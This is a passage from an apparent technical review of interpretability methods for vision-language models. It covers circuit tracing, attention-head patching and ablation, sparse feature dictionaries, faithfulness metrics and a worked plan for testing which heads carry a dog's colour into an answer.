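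The control experiment used questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" paired with irrelevant photographs. Removing the top-scoring patches changed almost nothing, but removing any other patches would presumably have had just as little effect, because the answer doesn't depend on the photograph. The traced circuits are better evidence because they had few connections from the image to the answer.

In their last experiment, Damianos and colleagues tested whether the shape of a circuit can reveal a hallucination. They traced circuits for 150 answers to questions from HaloQuest, a dataset for studying visual hallucination. GPT-5 had labelled 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. The researchers described each circuit with five numbers, such as how many layers it spanned and how far apart its ends were in the text. A simple classifier given these numbers reached an AUROC of 0.68, compared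 with 0.55 for random guessing.

So the signal is weak, and it may not come from visual grounding. The most influential measure was the distance between tokens, which averaged 64.5 for hallucinated answers and 69.6 for correct ones. A difference in the length of the questions or answers could produce that gap. Mann and colleagues' probe on LLaVA's hidden states did far better, although on much simpler yes-or-no questions.

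They also checked whether each feature has a single meaning. Only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer responded to just one token (a word or word fragment), and about half responded to between 21 and 100. This test is too strict, because a good "dog" feature should respond to "dog", "dogs" and "puppy". But 45 features responded to all 2,413 tokens in the test, so a label for one of those would mean very little.

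### Following a number through the heads

*Counting Circuits* still studies heads, but it tries to work out what each one contributes. Most of its analysis uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B and pictures of black dots.

The first experiment applied activation patching to 100 pairs of images with different numbers of dots, such as three and five, and counted how often the answer changed to match the other image. Before layer 15 of 28, copying the states of the visual tokens usually changed the answer. From layer 15 on, this effect dropped sharply, while the effect of patching the last token of the prompt grew and peaked at layer 23. Patching the words of the question had little effect. Kim and colleagues also found that image information enters mainly at the final positions.

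Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same pattern. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the visual tokens also lost their influence, but the last prompt token never took over from them. Results from LLaVA-1.5 may therefore be a poor guide to how newer models count.

Next, the team patched one head at a time and measured the change in the answer's logit. Of the 784 heads, 43 had an effect above the team's threshold. The largest effect came from head 26 in layer 26, which gave only 3.4% of its attention to the image.

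To find out what such a head writes, *Counting Circuits* introduces HeadLens. It takes the head's output $h_i$, applies the head's own part of the output matrix $W_O$, and decodes the result:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U\,T(h_i W_O^{i}) + c\big), \qquad T(z) = Az + b$$

$U$ and $c$ together form the model's output layer. $T$ is a translator that corrects for the difference between middle-layer vectors and final ones. The team trains one translator per layer to predict the model's final output from all the heads together, then applies it to single heads.

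The correct number ranked first 55% of the time for head 26 in layer 26 and 77% of the time for head 25 in the same layer. Head 10 in layer 18 was also among the five most important heads, and 94% of its attention went to the image, but the correct number ranked first for that head only 3% of the time.

The constant $b$ in HeadLens is the same for every head in a layer, so if the translator learned it from counting questions, it could push any head's decoded output towards digits. A number among a head's top words is therefore weak evidence that the head counts, unless it is the correct number, which is much better evidence because $b$ can't change with the image.

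Training a separate translator for every head, as the earlier method AttentionLens does, causes a bigger problem, because a flexible enough translator can find the answer in heads that don't contribute to it. The model's own answer came first for an average of 40.5% of heads' outputs with AttentionLens, compared with 15.7% with HeadLens. Both methods still picked out heads 24 to 26 in layer 26.

The paper calls its result a circuit, but it doesn't measure connections between heads. It sorts the heads into stages by layer, attention and decoded output, and it describes complete circuits as intractable because the models are large and have many backup heads. One could test a single connection by copying head 10's output from another image into the input of head 26 only, then checking whether head 26 writes the other number.

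The team also used these findings to improve the model. It fine-tuned the model on 8,000 synthetic images, with extra training for attention in the layers it had identified and sharper attention in the counting heads. This raised accuracy on two other counting datasets by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images accounted for 4.6 of those points. The head analysis may have contributed to the rest, but repeating the procedure with random heads and layers would test this more fairly.

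### Do public feature dictionaries cover images?

Training transcoders for every layer takes a lot of compute, so it would help to reuse public ones. The largest suite for a multimodal family is Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025), which has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. But McDougall and colleagues trained them only on text and chat data, so the training included no visual tokens. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The team trained its SAEs on the company's own pretraining data, and the description of the training doesn't mention images.

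Text SAEs may still work on visual tokens in some layers. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected CLIP to an unmodified Gemma 2 model and applied Gemma's text SAEs to the visual tokens. In early layers, the reconstruction was poor and the active features rarely matched the picture. Both improved until about layer 18 of 26.

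Kravets, Li and colleagues saw the same late improvement in Gemma 2 but not in Llama 3.1 8B (*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). To get around this, they trained the projector to produce visual tokens that the text SAEs can reconstruct, which made the active features match the picture about three times as often. As with Logit Lens Loss, though, the explanation applies to a modified model.

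Kravets and colleagues also checked whether features are most active on the objects they represent. With CLIP as the encoder for a small Gemma 2 model, the visual token that most activated an object's feature was inside the object's box only 20% of the time, compared with 93% for DINOv2. A CLIP-based model may therefore have an accurate "cat" feature that is most active on a patch outside the cat.

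Even extra training on images doesn't fully close the gap. When Naghashyar and colleagues adapted text SAEs to LLaVA-MORE, the unexplained variance was 0.037 for SAEs trained on visual tokens, compared with 0.005 for those trained on text tokens.

Researchers who want visual features therefore usually train their own dictionaries. *Line of Sight* (2025) did so for LLaVA-NeXT, and its human raters judged that features in later layers more often meant the same thing in images and text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) also trained its own, for one layer of a small Gemma 4 model. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) trained SAEs on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which language-model dictionaries don't cover. Yang and colleagues have released their transcoders, so at least Gemma-3-4B has a public set trained on images.

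### One wrong answer at three levels

The six-finger answer makes it easier to compare the methods. Only the circuit in this table comes from an experiment. The other two rows describe what the methods could plausibly find.

| Method | Possible finding | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Head score | A few late heads raise the logit of "5", and some earlier heads read from the hand | Whether those heads carry a count or just the fact that there is a hand |
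| Feature score | A feature for hands and the number five contributes strongly to "5" | What activates the feature, and how it reaches the answer |
| Circuit | The image activates the hand-with-five feature, which activates "five" and then the answer | Why the heads attended to the hand, and whether the encoder registered the sixth finger |

The circuit gives the most useful account of the mistake, but it depends on the most assumptions. If the transcoders missed a feature or a person mislabelled one, the explanation could be wrong even if every edge weight is correct. A head score needs no labels and comes from the original model, so it is more reliable but explains less.

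None of the three settles whether the encoder or the language model is at fault. To find out, one could make many pairs of pictures that differ only in whether the hand has a sixth finger. If a probe can't distinguish the two pictures in each pair from their visual tokens, the encoder probably lost the information about the finger. If it can, but the logits of "5" and "6" barely change between the two pictures, the language model received the information and didn't use it.

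## What does a comprehensive component-level analysis require?

Pairs of pictures that differ only in a sixth finger would make a good experiment because the two explanations of Gemma's mistake predict different results. Testing claims about attention heads and MLPs requires the same care. Experimenters have to choose an output to measure, a pair of inputs, a replacement for the removed components and a set of controls, and published results show that each choice can change the conclusion.

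### An output that separates the explanations

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which each explanation predicts a different answer. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked "What is the letter inside the star?" They then copied an internal state into this run from another run with a different strip and question.

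Suppose the model is asked to find the star in a strip that has the star in panel 1 and the heart in panel 4. The copied state comes from a run where it was asked to find the heart in another strip, which has the star in panel 2 and the heart in panel 3.

| What the copied state carried | Letter the model gives |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Panel 1 of its own strip |
| The other run's answer | Panel 3 of the other strip |
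| A location | Panel 3 of its own strip |
| The request for a heart | Panel 4 of its own strip |
| The layout of the other strip | Panel 2 of its own strip |

Copying the state from another run at the last position before the answer had almost no effect up to layer 20. In layers 23 to 29, it transferred the other run's location, and from layer 30 it transferred the other run's letter at least 95% of the time. So the model first determines the location and then retrieves the letter. A test that recorded only whether the answer changed would not have distinguished these two stages.

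Ordinary questions usually allow two distinct outcomes, but rarely five. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate components in text-only language models. For a pair of inputs, it takes the logit of the right answer to one and subtracts the logit of the right answer to the other. For the dog question, this could be the logit of "brown" minus the logit of "white".

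### Pairs of images that differ in one thing

Palit and colleagues made their second input by adding random noise to the image vectors. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues instead used pairs of photographs that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They tested their method, NOTICE, on BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B with questions about objects and actions, the states of objects, and facial expressions.

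With noise, only the last MLP layer seemed to matter, but with the photograph pairs, early and middle layers did. Palit and colleagues' finding that restoring BLIP's late layers helped most may therefore depend heavily on the noise.

Golovanevsky and colleagues trust the pairs because they gave results similar to those from changing the words of the question or editing the picture with an image generator. That is reasonable, though nobody knows the true answer for either model. A pair can also isolate one property, such as the animal, which noise over the whole image cannot do.

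Two photographs can still differ in background, pose and lighting, so Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, edited one region of a single photograph. GPT-4o proposed a change, such as "red" to "green", and image tools outlined the object and repainted it. The researchers inspected the edited pictures and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or had changed something else.

They also kept only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit and differently afterwards. This filter gives a clear signal but excludes every case in which the model ignored the edited region. An analysis that filters its pairs this way should report how many it dropped.

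Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP connected objects in the image with the text in roughly layers 5 to 10, and attributes and relations in roughly layers 9 to 15. Image pairs can also help find individual attention heads, but both studies' conclusions about heads go somewhat beyond their evidence.

Golovanevsky and colleagues found seven heads in LLaVA that mattered in every task, whether the image or the text was changed. These heads mostly avoided patches with abnormally high attention, so the team concluded that LLaVA's heads don't link words to image regions. But the team drew attention maps only for these seven. Another dozen heads mattered only when the image changed, and those are better candidates for linking words to regions.

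Wang and colleagues looked for harmful heads as well as helpful ones. Removing the ten most harmful heads raised LLaVA's average accuracy on their yes-or-no questions from 84.7% to 88.5%, while removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. Removing the ten most helpful heads lowered accuracy to 82.3%.

Some of the harmful heads may simply favour the answer "no". Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised accuracy on POPE's questions about popular objects from 85.8% to 86.6%, and raised the share of present objects that the model recognised by 3.1 points. If half the questions have the answer "yes", the share of absent objects that the model wrongly said were present must also have risen, by about 1.5 points.

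### What to put in a removed component's place

Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the difference between the logits of "brown" and "white" for a photograph of a brown dog. It adds 2.0 on average over many photographs, and 0.5 on a copy of this photograph in which the dog is recoloured white.

| Replacement | Effect of removing the head | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.0 | Everything the head writes, including what it writes for every picture |
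| Mean over many photographs | 1.0 | How this photograph differs from the average one |
| Output for the recoloured photograph | 2.5 | What changes when the dog is white instead of brown |

Zero ablation can do damage unrelated to the dog, because it also removes the part of the output that never changes, which later layers have learned to depend on. Mean ablation keeps that part, but the average of many outputs may be a vector that no real picture produces. The mean also still encodes "brown" if most of the photographs contain brown dogs.

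Resampled ablation replaces a head's output with its output from a run on another input, so the head stays in a state it can reach. With a matched pair, this measures the property that differs between the two pictures. With random pictures, the result depends on which pictures are drawn, so one has to average over many.

Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. This is hard to justify because each head has its own value and output matrices. The same entry can represent different things in two heads, so the average may not be a meaningful input to the replaced head's output matrix.

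### Self-repair and backup routes

The effect of removing a component can understate its usual contribution, whatever value replaces its output. Suppose one head adds 2.0 to the logit of "brown", and a later head adds 1.5 more than usual when that contribution is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the logit by only 0.5. Researchers call this self-repair, and Gandelsman and colleagues suspected it in CLIP.

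Self-repair can happen without a backup head. The final normalisation in Vicuna divides the residual vector by a measure of its length. Removing a large term can shorten the vector, in which case the normalisation scales up the remaining terms.

One can detect self-repair by removing the head twice, first with all later components and the normalisation frozen at their original values, then with everything running normally. In the example, the logit falls by 2.0 the first time and 0.5 the second, so the net response of the rest of the model offsets 1.5 of the drop.

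A second route that was already active can hide a head's importance in the same way. In the letter task, 32 heads at the last position read the letter from the chosen panel. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the image, 88.2% of answers were still correct, because tokens between the shape's name and the last position had also read the letter. When they blocked both routes, 2.6% of answers were correct.

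This is why an analysis has to test groups of heads. Kim and colleagues' regression over random groups is one way to find them. Gandikota and colleagues used a procedure that needs less computation on Qwen3-VL-8B's 1,152 heads. They ranked the heads one at a time on 200 pairs, chose the group size on another 100, and reported results on 500 pairs not used for either choice. Because this procedure ranks heads individually, a head with a good backup may still rank too low to enter the group.

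Results on text models also suggest that measuring the effect of one connection at a time can mislead. Mueller and colleagues computed the exact effect of removing each connection by itself, and this did worse than some approximate methods on Qwen-2.5. They suspect that individual effects predict joint effects poorly, but they also ran the exact method on fewer examples because it was slow, which may have contributed to the result. The method that handled many connections at once wasn't the best either.

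### Positions and parts of the model

An attention head does different things at different positions, so a claim about it should specify where it reads and where it writes. In the letter task, 16 heads act at the word that names the shape and compute the location, and another 16 carry the location to the last position. An experiment at the last position alone would miss the first group.

A head's queries, keys and values are also worth testing separately, because copying its whole output mixes their effects. At the shape's name, copying the queries of eight heads from the other run moved the request in 81.0% of cases. Giving eight heads the other image's keys moved the layout in 83.1%.

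Individual heads are harder to isolate in newer models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, groups of four heads share their keys and values, so changing a key normally affects all four. Gandikota and colleagues avoided this by recomputing the attention scores for one head at a time.

They ran the image encoder once for each picture and never intervened on it, so their results, like Yang and colleagues' circuits, start at the visual tokens. Covering the whole route from image to answer would require patching the encoder's layers, the projector's output, and the language model's heads and MLPs.

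A comprehensive analysis must also include the MLPs. Wang and colleagues decoded the outputs of LLaVA's layers and found that attention often produced cues such as "ski" or "woman", while the MLPs produced the final "yes" or "no".

### How to score a set of components

Mueller and colleagues measure the faithfulness of a set $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two answers, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. $m(C)$ is the value of $m$ when every component outside $C$ is ablated.

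A set can score above 1, the full model's score, if it leaves out components that work against the answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, where $k$ is the share of the model's connections in the set:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Suppose $f$ is 1.4 for all sets with less than half of the connections and 1.0 for larger ones. CPR is then 1.2, which is higher than the full model's 1, while CMD is 0.2 because the smaller sets behave differently from the model. CPR is more useful for finding components that help, and CMD for explaining the model, including its mistakes.

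Integrating over sizes also prevents a researcher from reporting only the size that looks best. But neither measure replaces Kim and colleagues' completeness test, which can reveal backup heads outside the set.

Faithfulness scores depend on both the ablation and the metric used. Kadir and Sonntag cite *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) for this point. In MIB, for example, one approximate method had a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 when it searched for components with resampled ablation, and 0.29 when it used mean ablation.

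That comparison favours resampling, because the benchmark also used resampling to test the sets. Mueller and colleagues built another model with a known circuit, so they could check whether each method found the right connections. On that model, mean ablation did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73 for resampling. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only alongside the ablation, input pair and output used to compute it.

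The set of components found can also be unstable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used MIB, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked well. For a VLM, one could repeat the search on different samples of image pairs and keep only the heads that appear consistently.

### Heads chosen by where they attend

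Many studies choose heads by their attention and intervene on them only afterwards. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel of six-panel comic strips. They ranked the heads by how much the last prompt token attended to the panel they asked about, and called the top 100 gaze heads. When they forced these heads to attend to a chosen panel, the answer described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% for random heads. Forcing all the heads to attend to the chosen panel made the output incoherent.

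*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* ranks attention heads by how much they attend to an object while the model writes the coordinates of its bounding box, and calls the highest-ranking ones visual retrieval heads. Masking 20 of them lowered accuracy at locating objects by up to 80 percentage points, while masking random heads had little effect. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking visual retrieval heads also cut accuracy on Spatial457, a set of spatial questions, from 78.2% to 36.9%.

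Other researchers have proposed localization heads, which attend to a compact area of the image, and CoRe heads, which Kadir and Sonntag say are also selected by where they attend. These labels could refer to the same heads or to different ones. The original tests can't show which, because one team redirected its heads and another masked its own.

### Twelve ways to choose 100 heads

Kadir and Sonntag applied both tests to the same sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. They scored each head by the average attention it gave to the relevant part of an image, and varied three choices:

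- The query either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck.").
- They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the words of the query or the generated answer.
- The images were strips of either comic panels or COCO photographs.

Together these give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 settings, each with its own top 100 heads. The table shows how many heads two settings typically shared when they differed in only one choice.

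| What changed | Heads shared, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 96–99 |
| Images | 84 |
| Type of query | 55 |
| Where attention was measured from | 49 |

Two random sets of 100 heads would share about nine, so even the last row shows more agreement than chance. But about half the selected heads depended on where the researchers measured attention from, so calling any of these sets "the" visual heads of the model would be misleading.

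### Does the model need these heads?

To measure necessity, Kadir and Sonntag stopped a set of heads from attending to the image and asked the model to choose which of four lettered answers described the photograph. They measured how far the probability of the correct letter fell, then subtracted the fall for an unrelated photograph, because blocking heads that merely disrupts the model should lower the probability for both photographs.

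Two sets of heads stood out, both from queries that named an object, with attention measured from the words of the query. Their necessity scores were 0.116 with comics and 0.126 with photographs. For each set, the researchers drew 250 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. The random sets scored about zero on average, and the two chosen sets scored 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above that average.

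Those distances are so large partly because the random sets hardly varied. In a repeat of the test, masking either chosen set lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to about 0.88. The model uses these heads, but it usually answers correctly without them. They are "necessary" only in the sense that they matter more than random heads.

Masking these heads might still damage the model generally, so Kadir and Sonntag tested for this by also masking sets such as the heads with the most attention on text or on sinks. These sets scored at most 0.025. The 100 heads with the most attention on the image scored −0.002, so attending heavily to the image doesn't make a head necessary.

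The effect came from the words of the question and its options. Masking the photograph-based set only at the positions of those words gave a score of 0.140, and masking it only at the last position gave zero. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results on questions that list the possible answers.

No set of heads chosen by attention from the last token, including the gaze heads, beat its random controls on necessity. The model may still use gaze heads, because the letter task showed that it can answer without one route to the image if another has already supplied the answer.

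*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* also differs on where to measure attention. It found the most important heads by measuring attention at the tokens of the generated answer rather than the query. The tasks may explain the difference, since writing the coordinates of a box takes many tokens and choosing a letter takes one.

### Can these heads steer the answer?

For steerability, Kadir and Sonntag showed the model four photographs in a grid. They forced a set of heads to attend first to the photograph that matched the correct answer $c$, then to a wrong one $d$, and compared the probabilities:

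$$\text{CERS} = P(c \mid \text{steer to } c) - P(c \mid \text{steer to } d)$$

A score of 0.5 could mean that the correct answer's probability was 0.9 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. None of the 12 sets steered better than random heads from the same layers by more than chance could explain. The photograph-based set that did best on necessity scored 0.148, while its random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84.

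With such a wide range, one random set is a poor control. Gandikota and Bau compared gaze heads with one random set of 100 heads, and *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* also used only one random set. This weakens the original evidence for gaze heads but doesn't refute it, because describing a comic panel is a different task from choosing among four photographs.

The strength of the steering may explain much of the result. Steering adds a number $\beta$ to a head's attention scores for the chosen region before the softmax and subtracts it for the rest of the image. The standard value, 10,000, puts practically all of the head's attention on the region, so a head that normally attends to the question stops doing so. Forcing this on 100 heads could easily have large and erratic effects, regardless of which heads are chosen.

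In a pilot with $\beta = 3$, the two sets that had stood out on necessity scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Gaze heads found with comics also beat their random sets, but those found with photographs did not. Kadir and Sonntag don't treat this as proof, because they used only five random sets for each comparison, and a set no better than random would beat all five about one time in six.

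Weak steering also biases the comparison, because it shifts a head's attention more when the head already attends to the image. At $\beta = 3$, a head that gives 10% of its attention to the region, 10% to the rest of the image and 80% to text would then give the region 71%, while a head that starts with 1%, 3% and 96% would reach only 17%. The chosen sets gave the image three to six times as much attention as the random ones, so the same $\beta$ moved them further. A fair test would match the random heads on image attention as well as layer.

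Copying realistic queries gives better evidence that particular heads can steer the model than forcing attention does. In the letter task, Gandikota and colleagues copied the queries of the 32 heads that had the largest effect when patched. The answer moved to the other location in 74.0% of cases, compared with none for random heads. Copying the queries of the 100 published gaze heads moved the answer in 64.2% of cases, so choosing heads by their causal effect gave a smaller and more effective set.

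### Which results carry over?

The full comparison of 12 settings covers only Qwen3-VL-8B. On Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, the best type of head set was still more necessary than random heads, but its scores fell to 0.054 and 0.029. Kadir and Sonntag also tested five further models, using one random set per comparison. In Qwen3.5-9B, gaze heads were about as necessary as the other sets, so their low score on Qwen3-VL-8B doesn't generalize to all models.

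Gaze heads don't appear in every model. The best steering accuracy was between 62.7% and 83.1% in seven models, but 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 8.3% in Bunny-3B. Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that such heads form when developers train the image encoder together with the language model, which didn't happen for LLaVA or Bunny. This possibility is another reason to include the encoder in an analysis.

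Testing several models is less informative if they share a language model. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* found that masking the heads identified in Magma-8B cut LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy at locating objects from 85.8% to 5.8%. Both models are built on Llama 3, so this result is good evidence that the heads came from Llama, but little evidence about models built on other language models.

### A plan for one question

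Suppose someone claims that a small set of attention heads carries a dog's colour from the image into LLaVA's answer. A reasonable test of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads would start with 800 photographs of brown dogs and a copy of each with the dog recoloured white. LLaVA must answer "brown" for the original and "white" for the copy, and the researcher should report how many pairs fail this check.

The output $m$ is the logit of "brown" minus the logit of "white". To ablate a head on the brown-dog photograph, one replaces its outputs at every position after the image with those from the white-dog run. Faithfulness is then

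$$f = \frac{m - m_{\text{white}}}{m_{\text{brown}} - m_{\text{white}}}$$

Ablating all 1,024 heads must give $f = 0$, up to rounding error, because image information can reach the text only through attention. Any other result means the code has a bug.

| Step | Calculation | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Record both runs for every pair | 800 × 2 | 1,600 |
| Check that ablating all heads gives zero | 200 | 200 |
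| Ablate each head alone on 200 pairs | 1,024 × 200 | 204,800 |
| Ablate random groups and fit a regression on 20 pairs | 10,000 × 20 | 200,000 |
| Compare 8 set sizes from both rankings, with 2 tests on 100 new pairs | 8 × 2 × 2 × 100 | 3,200 |
| Test faithfulness and completeness on the other 500 pairs | 2 × 500 | 1,000 |
| Ablate the set at each of about 20 text positions | 20 × 500 | 10,000 |
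| Patch the dog's tokens at 24 encoder layers and after the projector, and each of 32 MLPs | 57 × 200 | 11,400 |
| Run both tests on 100 random sets, matched on layer and image attention | 100 × 2 × 500 | 100,000 |
| Test 500 new pairs in which the dog and a cushion swap places | 3 × 500 | 1,500 |

That is 533,700 passes, or about 15 hours on one GPU if each takes a tenth of a second. Gradients could replace most of the single-head step. The best approximation in MIB needs about five steps per pair, so 200 pairs would take roughly 1,000 forward and backward passes. One would still have to check the highest-scoring heads by ablation.

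The set sizes double from 1 to 128 heads. The researcher picks the smallest set for which $f$ stays above 0.8 when every other head is ablated and falls below 0.2 when only the set is ablated. If no set of up to 128 heads passes both tests on the 100 pairs, the claim that a small set carries the colour fails.

A set that passes there can still fail on the final 500 pairs. If it restores less than 0.8 of the difference, it isn't sufficient to carry the colour. If it restores the difference but $f$ stays above 0.2 without it, the set is sufficient, but other heads can do the same job. If five or more of the 100 random sets do as well, we have no good reason to single out these heads.

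The last step checks what information the heads carry. Suppose the first photograph has a brown dog on the right and a red cushion on the left, and the second has a white dog on the left and a black cushion on the right. The researcher asks for the dog's colour in both, then copies the heads' outputs from the second run into the first. If the answer becomes "white", the heads carried the colour. If it becomes "red", they carried the dog's location, since the red cushion is on the left in the first photograph, and the claim is wrong even if the heads passed every other test.
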